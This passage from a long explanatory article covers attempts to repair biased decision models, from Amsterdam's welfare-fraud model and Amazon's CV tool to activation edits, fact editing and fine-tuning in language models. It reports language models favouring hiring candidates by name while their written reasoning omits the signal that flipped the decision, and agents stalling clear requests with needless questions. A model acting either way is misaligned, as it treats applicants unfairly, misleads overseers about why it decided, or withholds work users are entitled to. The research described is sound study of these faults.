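The developers then retrain the model on the weighted cases. Nationality no longer predicts the label there, so an input that is only a proxy for nationality no longer helps the model predict it. Amsterdam moved the weights in the same directions as in the table.

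Unlike the repair of the American health-risk score, Amsterdam's repair kept the labels and changed only how much each one counted. If a caseworker had wrongly judged a file suspicious, the model still learned from that mistake, with a smaller or larger weight.

The repair worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved scrutiny. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, recalled that the team could continue "because it was fair."

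The reweighting improved only what the team had set out to fix. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially, and that the disparity had also widened for full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not noticed the disparity for parents because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similarly warned that reweighting by migration background might help migrants overall while the model continued to discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

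### The bias changes direction

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags now had consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

| Who or what did the screening | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
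|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also flagged more people than the old process had, and the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation hardly changed. A City of Amsterdam account is more favorable, stating that the final evaluation found the model apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis "inconclusive". The two accounts conflict on performance, but the Lighthouse Reports version is easier to check because the organization used counts the city had produced at its request and published its analysis in detail.

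It is also unclear what the city could compare the pilot with. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the manual screening, which left no caseworkers' choices for comparison. But according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the journalists wrote with MIT Technology Review, a human reviewed the same applications at the same time. The city's plan for the pilot, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, helps explain the difference. The model would label every application first. An enforcement officer would then check the flagged ones, while ordinary benefits staff handled the rest and could still refer any that worried them. Staff would look at the applications, but the plan included no second, independent screening. If the city followed this plan, the claim that the model did no better than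 caseworkers rests on a comparison with earlier applications.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair word for the evidence on bias, because the percentage difference alone doesn't settle the question. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22%. Even a model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time by chance. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, that probability would fall to about 3%. A ratio of 1.22 would also have narrowly passed the test the city used for its holiday-rental model.

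### What the investigators could explain

They had a good idea of why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, because they came from investigations that somebody had already seen reason to open. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare recipients as a whole. A model trained on such a sample will score ordinary applicants too high. If half of the training cases but only 7% of real applicants needed investigating, and nothing else differed, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of needing it. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it would easily have solved this problem. The diagnosis is plausible but untested, because nobody tried raising the threshold.

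Lighthouse Reports calls the reversal "less straightforward" and does not name a cause. Several are possible. Reweighting may have overcorrected, since it made the model give more weight to warning signs in Western applicants, although this does not obviously explain the change for women. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the training data. Enforcement officers may have judged some groups' applications more leniently than others, which would change who counted as wrongly flagged. Some of the reversal may also have been chance.

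One way to test the first explanation is to score the pilot applications with the original model as well. If the original model would again have been harder on foreigners and men, the reweighting probably caused the reversal. If it, like the reweighted model, would have been harder on the Dutch and on women, the cause lies in the applicants or in the officers' judgements. But the city investigated people because the reweighted model had flagged them, so for most of those whom only the original model would have flagged, nobody knows whether the flag would have been right.

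The readable curves could have helped here. Each total is a sum, so the difference between two groups' average totals can be split into one part for each input or pair of inputs. A developer could see, for example, that half of the gap between men and women came from the number of addresses. This breakdown would explain why the model scored women higher and show which curve to change before testing again. It would not show whether the higher scores were mistaken, which is what bias meant in this case.

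Such an analysis requires the records of individual applicants. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing these, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned total numbers of right and wrong flags for each group. These totals cannot be traced back to a curve. The city had the records, but its own staff could not fully reproduce their earlier results, including the original split between training and test data. So outsiders could read the whole model but could not find the cause of its bias, more because data was missing than because of the mathematics.

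### Why the city stopped

The people Smart Check would screen had objected to it long before the pilot. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. The council considered it discriminatory to use a person's year of birth as a risk factor, and it objected to the use of personal data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that the plan was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

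The developers removed age and some other inputs in response. The council's members did not need access to the model's internal workings to propose this repair, but it did not persuade them to trust the system. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. She had asked the city whether the system would be to her advantage or disadvantage, which readable curves do not show. De Koning doubted that anything would have persuaded the council, because its members were so afraid of another scandal.

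After the pilot, de Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He conceded that they could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias" in the algorithm. City councillors agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

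Both positions were reasonable. Another year might have shown whether the reversal was real and whether a higher threshold would have helped, but applicants would have gone through needless investigations to provide the data. Amsterdam could stop after 1,600 applications because, unlike Rotterdam, it had measured bias before and during the pilot.

There is no good measure of how the episode affected public trust. The city asks welfare applicants whether they trust it. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, reports much lower trust among people whose applications the city had rejected. That pattern probably reflects the rejections more than Smart Check.

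The city was unusually open about the model, giving journalists the code and several versions of the model, but its public record is less complete. The Algorithm Register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, correctly lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still states that the model treats different groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it omits the pilot results. A resident who relied on the register would think the model was fair and effective and would not know why the city dropped it.

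### Back to the caseworkers

When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to screening applications on their own. The city knew that they were biased too, because it had tested them while developing the model, which few institutions do. Like the model in the pilot, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a decision to go back to the analog process", along with its biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said her group had always said so.

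Caseworkers can explain their suspicions, but nobody can plot their reasons as curves or retrain them on reweighted files. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, complained in the Pulitzer Center story that the city had made no systematic attempt to correct caseworkers' bias. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI again to evaluate applicants.

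In the 2024 letter, the City of Amsterdam admitted that it could not prevent bias entirely, since everyone has some, and said that a second person must check every decision on an application. It also planned a new enforcement pilot that would add random checks to those that staff make on suspicion. Random checks would show how often errors occur among people whom nobody suspected, which neither Smart Check's training data nor the 2023 pilot could show. The city could then tell whether its staff single out some groups more often than those groups' error rates justify.

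## Screening job applicants: Amazon's abandoned tool and edits inside language models

Amazon gave up on a biased model for screening job applicants several years before Amsterdam gave up on one for welfare. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people wrote programs that rated applicants from one to five stars based on their CVs. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on accounts from five people familiar with the work.

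The team built 500 models, each for a particular job type and location, and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, and more weight to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

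Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had caught, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models would not sort candidates in other ways that could prove discriminatory. The lender example had the same problem, since the neighbourhood rating still had the same effect after the college rating was deleted. Amazon's models involved 50,000 terms rather than two. An engineer can see that "women's" is a problem, but a verb like "executed" does not look like one, and thousands of such words may each be slightly more common on one sex's CVs.

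Whether the edits reduced the bias is unknown, because Dastin gives no ratings for men and women before or after them. By the start of 2017, executives had lost hope and Amazon had disbanded the team. Bias was only part of the reason, since the models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random. Amazon had little reason to keep repairing a model that could not pick good candidates, so the case does not prove that biased models cannot be repaired, though people often cite it as proof. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate anyone, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

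### An instruction not to discriminate

Employers can now screen applicants with a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. Such a model has no list of terms for an engineer to edit, so the obvious substitute is to tell it, in plain English, not to discriminate.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this works. Adam Karvonen is an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They took just over 100 real CVs from people in information technology and changed only the names and pronouns, so that each CV seemed to come from a Black or white man or woman. They then asked each model whether to interview the candidate, and included in the prompt one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs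 on fair hiring.

The instructions worked in this simple setting, where the average gaps in interview rates were around two percentage points or less. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. With the instructions still in the prompt and Meta's description added, the average gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to nearly 12 points in Mistral Small 24B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The gap was between 6 and 9 points in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under some individual instructions, the gap reached 15 points.

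Small changes to the prompt could shrink the gaps or bring them back. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap mostly disappeared, although GPT-4o's still averaged almost 4 points. When the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, gaps of about 5 to 8 points returned. A company that tested its prompt and then made the role more selective would have had no warning that the gaps had returned.

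Where these gaps were significant, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the reverse of the bias in Amazon's tool. The diversity language from Meta's careers page was a possible cause, so Karvonen and Marks deleted all of it and reran the test, but the gaps stayed about the same size. This ruled out that language as the source of the preference, but they did not establish what the source was.

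Some of the effect may come from harder decisions. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% with Meta's details. A model that accepts nearly everyone has few borderline CVs on which a name could change the result. The preference may have been there all along, and the simple tests may have given reassuring results mostly because they were too easy to reveal it.

### Taking the names off

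An employer might try removing names from CVs. Karvonen and Marks did this and added a line to each CV saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two areas, Washington and Atlanta. The average gaps reached 7.6 points in favour of candidates from the Black colleges. Amazon's models had used the names of women's colleges in much the same way, but to the disadvantage of candidates who attended them.

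The researchers concede that a college can signal prestige or region as well as race. Their best evidence that race was responsible came later, from the repair.

How much anonymising a CV helps depends on what else it contains. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese-style CVs and found that they favoured women, and that explicit fairness instructions were not enough to stop this. Names carried most of the information about gender. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs and found bias arising from subtle social and cultural markers that remain after the name is removed.

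### Reasons that leave out the cause

A language model's written reasoning can fail to reveal discrimination in its decisions. Karvonen and Marks collected the reasoning from the commercial models in the conditions where the decisions were measurably biased. They searched it for keywords and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any mention of race or gender as a reason.

They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. In one scenario, it recommended interviews 10 to 11 points more often for Black and for female candidates. For 63 CVs, changing only the demographic signal flipped the decision, and none of the model's reasoning in those cases acknowledged the signal.

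One pair shows how this can happen without any obvious falsehood. The CV described a military IT specialist with about 20 years' experience and an engineering degree. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the experience was all in government and the format could be more polished, but that the skills were transferable, and it recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it rejected him, citing the same two weaknesses. If Baker asked a recruiter why, the recruiter could give him an accurate list of his CV's weak points, but he would not learn from it that the same weak points had not mattered under another name.

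This bias is only visible when someone runs the CV twice and compares the answers, which an employer can do but an applicant usually cannot. A screening decision is easy to justify after the fact. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on tasks that a model cannot do without it, such as hard problems with several steps.

Asking models for reasons does not reliably make their decisions fairer either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, the average departure from a fair result rose slightly when models had to give a rationale, from 0.201 to 0.222 when they compared candidates directly and from 0.702 to 0.759 when they scored and shortlisted them, although some models improved.

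### Moving a value to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to change the model from the inside. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which each layer of the network recalculates. They found the directions in these activations that track race and gender, and gave every candidate the same position along them.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. The steps below use two, with invented values.

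1. Run the model on text about each group and average the activations. Suppose the averages are (9, 5) for one group and (3, 1) for the other.
2. Subtract one average from the other, which gives (6, 4). Divide each number by how much it normally varies, say 2 and 1, so that a number which always swings widely does not dominate. This gives (3, 4). Shrink the result to length 1 to get the direction, u = (0.6, 0.8).
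3. Calculate each group's value along the direction by multiplying and adding. The first group gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 9.4 and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The midpoint, b, is 6.
4. Whenever the model runs, move each activation v along the direction until its value equals the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the value of v along the direction, calculated as in step 3. Suppose the same CV produces (7.5, 5) under one name and (4.5, 1) under another.

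| | Activation | Value along u | Change needed | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | (7.5, 5) | 8.5 | −2.5 | (6, 3) |
| Second name | (4.5, 1) | 3.5 | +2.5 | (6, 3) |

The two activations are now identical, so later layers cannot treat the candidates differently. In a real model, the two versions also differ in ways that the direction does not capture, so some of the gap can remain.

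The researchers applied the edit at every layer and every word. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero, a simpler method, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The edit does not alter the weights, so somebody has to keep applying it each time the model runs. (Whether locating a fault helps developers change the weights permanently is a separate matter.)

The researchers derived the directions from artificial decision scenarios that signalled race and gender through names, then tested the edit on real CVs. The second test helps in judging the repair, because a direction that reflected only quirks of the artificial text would probably have had no effect on real CVs.

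### What the edit fixed and what it cost

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four models with downloadable weights. They report that it reduced gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all cases. The table gives results for prompts that included details about Meta, with gaps in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the figures the researchers published for each instruction. The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

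| Model | Average racial gap, before → after | Largest racial gap after, under one instruction | Candidates accepted, before → after | Exam score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → 0.6 | 3.2 | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → 0.5 | 1.4 | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 0.9 | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.7 | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

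The reductions are large, and the edit also worked with General Motors' details and a demand for selectivity. It also shrank the gaps in the college test, even though nobody had used college names to find the direction. This is a good localisation result and suggests that the college gaps came from race.

The ceiling of 2.5 points slightly understates the remaining gaps because it applies to averages over the four instructions, and gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the repair, Gemma-3 12B slightly favoured Black candidates under three instructions and favoured white candidates by 2.7 points under the fourth, so its average gap was almost zero. An employer would use only one instruction, and under one of them the same model's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. Each figure is based on about 220 pairs, so a gap of 2.7 points amounts to six decisions and could easily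 be chance. The remaining gaps are therefore a reason for more testing rather than proof that the repair failed.

Mistral and Gemma-2 lost little general ability, scoring 0.1 and 0.5 points lower on the exam. The Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. The researchers link these larger drops to the unusually large numbers in Gemma-3's activations.

The edit could also change how strict a model was. Karvonen and Marks attribute the shifts in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, which fits the results for Mistral. It accepted about 34% of white and 46% of Black candidates before the edit and about 33% of each afterwards, so it closed the gap by rejecting Black candidates it would previously have accepted. The results for Gemma-3 12B are harder to explain this way. Its acceptance rates rose from 48% for white and 59% for Black candidates to 67% for both, whereas closing the gap alone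 would have left the rate between 48% and 59%. An employer who applied this edit would have to decide again how many people to interview.

### How much understanding the repair needed

Karvonen and Marks present their result as a success for interpretability, and it is a much better repair than deleting words was at Amazon. They located where the models represented race and gender and evened out the difference, without needing to know why the models favoured Black and female candidates. For an employer, a repair without that explanation may be enough.

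The repair required access to the models' weights. The researchers could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini from outside, but they tried the edit only on the four open models. A company that rents a commercial model has to ask its maker to make the edit.

Somebody also had to name the bias in advance, because finding a direction takes two labelled groups. The study covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, not age, disability, pregnancy or other ethnic groups. If a model marked down people with gaps in their employment history and nobody suspected it, the edit would not correct it. The researchers looked for an early warning by checking whether internal features related to race and gender were more prominent in models that later turned out biased. They saw a suggestive correlation in a small number of models, but could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions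 would fail.

Finally, the concept has to be represented by something as simple as one direction. Race and gender, as signalled by names, apparently are in these four models, but a vaguer fault, such as poor judgement about which experience is relevant to a job, might not be.

Even a perfect edit of this kind would only stop a model from giving the same CV a different answer under a different name. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details masked. They work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model, so their comparison with their own product deserves caution. For each model, they calculated the share of each racial group that scored above the median, then divided the lowest share by the highest. American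 regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Eight of the nine general models fell below 0.8 on race, including GPT-4o at 0.774, although GPT-4o treated men and women almost equally. Differences in the CVs themselves may account for some of this, and moving every activation to the midpoint would not remove those differences.

### A weaker result on smaller models

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had tried a similar repair two months before Karvonen and Marks, but with less success (*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*). They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, short invented profiles of applicants for university places and jobs. Names signalled whether the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted about 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black ones.

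Instructing the models not to discriminate failed even in this simple setting. The instruction more than doubled Gemma's measured bias in hiring and led LLaMA to accept nearly every applicant.

Nguyen and Tan did not average two groups. They trained a program to find a part of the activation, which they called a race subspace, such that swapping that part between two applicants changed the decision just as swapping their names would. For an applicant t who receives the race information of an applicant s,

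new activation = (everything outside the subspace, from t) + (the subspace part, from s).

The best subspace reproduced the effect of a name swap in up to 85% of tests in Gemma and in 72% in LLaMA. In Gemma it took up 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, far more than a single direction. To remove the bias, the researchers replaced the part of the activations in the subspace with its average over all races.

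The bias score ranges from 0, where race never changes a decision, to 50, where every profile is accepted for two races and refused for the other two. The repair cut Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. LLaMA's bias fell by 32% in admissions, but the repair did not work for its hiring decisions.

Editing a race subspace that the researchers had found in Gemma's admissions decisions also reduced bias in its hiring decisions. But when they presented the same facts as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit cut the average acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias sharply, but replacing the entire activation with an average reduced it almost as much, so the improvement could not be attributed to the race subspace.

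Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures, and took their directions from unrelated text partly to see whether their own repair would work in a different setting. It did, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Karvonen and Marks used models four to thirteen times as large and edited every layer at every word, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the final word. Larger models may also represent race more consistently. A developer using a different model would have to test the repair on that model, and again after changing the prompt.

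### Evidence from 2026

Later work supports the finding of bias more firmly than the repair. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models matched pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real job advertisements. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. The 13 newer models showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of at most 3 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Most of the newer models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

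These racial gaps are much smaller than the ones Karvonen and Marks found, possibly because the prompts named the employer but didn't describe its culture or demand the top 10%. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender. OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to favouring Black names to favouring neither, and Gao and colleagues think changes in training probably caused this. If so, a developer can remove a bias by ordinary retraining, without anyone finding a direction inside the model, although the bias may reverse before it disappears.

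*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for expertise in model activations, and pushing a model along it changed how many candidates the model hired. Directions other than race and gender can therefore affect hiring, and a stereotype about how competent a candidate seems might act through this one. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) added the average difference between demographic groups to a model's activations and counted how many credit decisions flipped. It argues that a model whose decisions look fair can still hold information about group membership that could change them. Both papers show that directions influence decisions, but not that removing a direction leaves a hiring system fair.

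There is also some evidence that reducing one bias can worsen others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found this with several methods, including one that subtracts a direction in a model's last five layers, though it tested them on stereotyped sentences rather than CVs. Amsterdam's reweighting had a similar result for parents, so an employer who edits out race and gender would be wise to also check for bias by age and disability.

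### Mobley v. Workday

The court hearing the largest legal test of hiring software is still a long way from deciding whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims go forward in June 2026, including one that the software filters people by proxies such as gaps in employment. In September the applicants asked to sue as a class. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, their motion relies on large statistical disparities in rejections and on how many rejections arrived at night or at weekends. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports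 that on 10 November Workday opposed the motion and asked the judge to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who allege age discrimination. The company denies discriminating. It argues that employers configure the software and make the decisions themselves, and that there is no proof its tools assessed most of these applications. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog's summary of the filings, Workday also says that the data the applicants obtained contain no ages and that their expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

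## Whether finding the responsible component helps developers retrain a model

The edit that evened out hiring decisions did not change the model's weights, so somebody had to apply it every time the model ran. A developer would usually rather change the weights once. Many researchers assume that this requires finding the faulty component first. If they are right, developers cannot properly repair a model that nobody can interpret.

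Developers can retrain a model without understanding it, so the assumption, taken strictly, is false. It is still an open question whether finding the responsible component leads to a better repair than training the model on corrected examples and letting any part of it change.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The assumption drew much of its support from work on single facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model probably no longer answers "Seattle". The third run keeps the noise but restores one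 of the recorded activations. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information about the fact. Researchers often express the result as a share of the lost probability:

tracing effect = (P restored − P noised) ÷ (P normal − P noised)

If noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation brings it back to 0.7, the effect is 0.75, the share of the lost probability that was recovered. Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name. Most of the effect there came from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one word at a time.

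They then rewrote facts at that spot. Their editing method, ROME, treats a block's weights W as a lookup table that turns a key k (the pattern for "Space Needle") into a value (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changed the weights to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the other keys and is included to keep the edit from changing their outputs. Suppose C is left out, the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and the key for Big Ben is (0, 1). The update then changes only the first column of W, so the model still places Big Ben in London. Real keys overlap, so editing one fact can also affect others.

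In a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But the edit might have worked just as well somewhere else, so this result doesn't show that tracing had found the right place to edit.

### The best place to edit

Meng and colleagues compared layers only on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They traced each fact, edited it at nine layers and checked whether edits worked better where the tracing effect was stronger.

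Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer the researchers tested except the last, so there was little variation in its success for tracing to predict. But the result also held for editing methods whose success varied more, and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, and it added the most on an artificial task that copied the tracing procedure, in which they trained the model to answer correctly despite the noise.

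Hase and colleagues suggest that a language model builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, but that may not be the best place to change the fact.

The traced location can also depend on how a fact is phrased. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, reports that tracing the Eiffel Tower's location led to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings was used. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so *LACUNA* (2026) offers a testbed in which researchers choose where a model will store some information before it sees the data. They can then check whether localisation methods find the right place.

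How well tracing predicts where edits will succeed may also depend on the model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. They moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared editing success with the tracing effect in the same layers. In LLaDA, the two rose and fell together almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the early-to-middle layers, but editing success followed a different pattern. Bad tracing is unlikely to explain this mismatch, because two other localisation methods agreed almost perfectly with tracing in Dream.

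The figure for LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing a particular fact helps in editing that fact. Park and Jo averaged over many facts and compared layers. A developer who can measure how well edits work at each layer has little need for tracing, and Park and Jo chose their own layers this way.

An edit could fail even at a good layer. In LLaDA, success fell from 92% when the new answer was a single token (a word or part of one) to 27% when it was four tokens long. Park and Jo had prepared the edit for a row of blanks, but the model also had to work from half-filled answers as it wrote. When they included half-filled answers in the preparation, success on four-token answers rose to 73%. The diagnosis that led to this improvement was about how the model writes an answer, not where it stores the fact.

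### An agent that asks needless questions

Correcting a wrong fact is a narrow repair, and institutions more often need to correct a behaviour that should depend on the circumstances, such as when to refer a case to a human. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested localisation on such a fault. They gave language models a one-line order, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. The model had to either act on one item or ask a question. If the list contained only one draft for Sam, asking which draft to ship was unnecessary. Each scenario was paired with another that had the same order but a different list, which made the order ambiguous and a question appropriate. A good repair would stop the needless questions and keep the useful ones.

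The researchers, at the University of Pisa, needed models that sometimes asked needless questions and sometimes acted, so that they could compare the two behaviours. Only five of 13 candidate families qualified. The others always asked, never asked or could not stick to the reply format. Four of the five responded to roughly 84% to 90% of clear requests with needless questions, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so for about 36%.

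In place of a human supervisor, a simple program with access to the right answers marked each unnecessary question. Two people checked samples of its judgments and agreed closely with them, although one was the first author.

To locate the fault, the researchers examined the model's activations just before it began its reply. At each layer, they trained a classifier to find the direction that best separates asking from acting. They then took clear requests that they had not used in this training and that the model had met with a question. When they moved the activation along that direction at one layer, 72% to 100% of the questions turned into actions, depending on the family.

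Those figures come from pushing the activation well past the value that is typical when the model acts. Moving it only to the typical value removed 12% to 20% of the questions in four families and 75% in Phi-4. The researchers tested random directions only at this gentler setting, where they removed at most one question in 74, so the fair comparison in most families is 12% to 20% against almost nothing. That is still good evidence that the direction influences the decision, though the effect is smaller than in the headline result. The layer that worked best was anywhere from 55% to 81% of the way through the model, so a developer could not use its position in one family to locate it in another.

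As with the hiring edit, the researchers could apply this correction while the model ran. In Qwen, they applied it only when the activations indicated that the request was clear and the model was about to ask a question. Over three runs of 200 new scenarios, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and the model still asked nearly all its useful questions. A written instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the results worse in every run.

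### Localised and ordinary fine-tuning compared

Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the repair permanent by fine-tuning each model in two ways on the same corrected examples. Localised fine-tuning could change only the layers around the one they had identified, while ordinary fine-tuning could change every layer.

They fixed the conditions for a pass in advance. The supervisor's interventions had to fall by at least half, and so did the supervisor's overall burden, which also counts the time spent watching:

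burden = (cases watched + 2 × interventions) ÷ all cases

The model could lose no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions and no more than 5 points on a short test of general ability.

| Model | Needless questions removed by one direction (strong push) | Localised fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97% | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Failed 3 of 3, losing 11 to 14 useful questions |
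| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | Failed its only run and never asked anything | Passed its only run |
| OLMo-3 7B | 72% | Failed 3 of 3, losing 12 to 15 useful questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 95% | Failed 3 of 3, losing 51 to 92 useful questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning could repair a model without localisation. Outside Qwen, it passed in nine of ten runs and needed only a record of which questions had been needless and what the model should have done instead. Successful localisation also did not guarantee a good repair. In Mistral Nemo, one direction controlled the decision almost completely, but fine-tuning the layers around it eliminated most of the model's useful questions.

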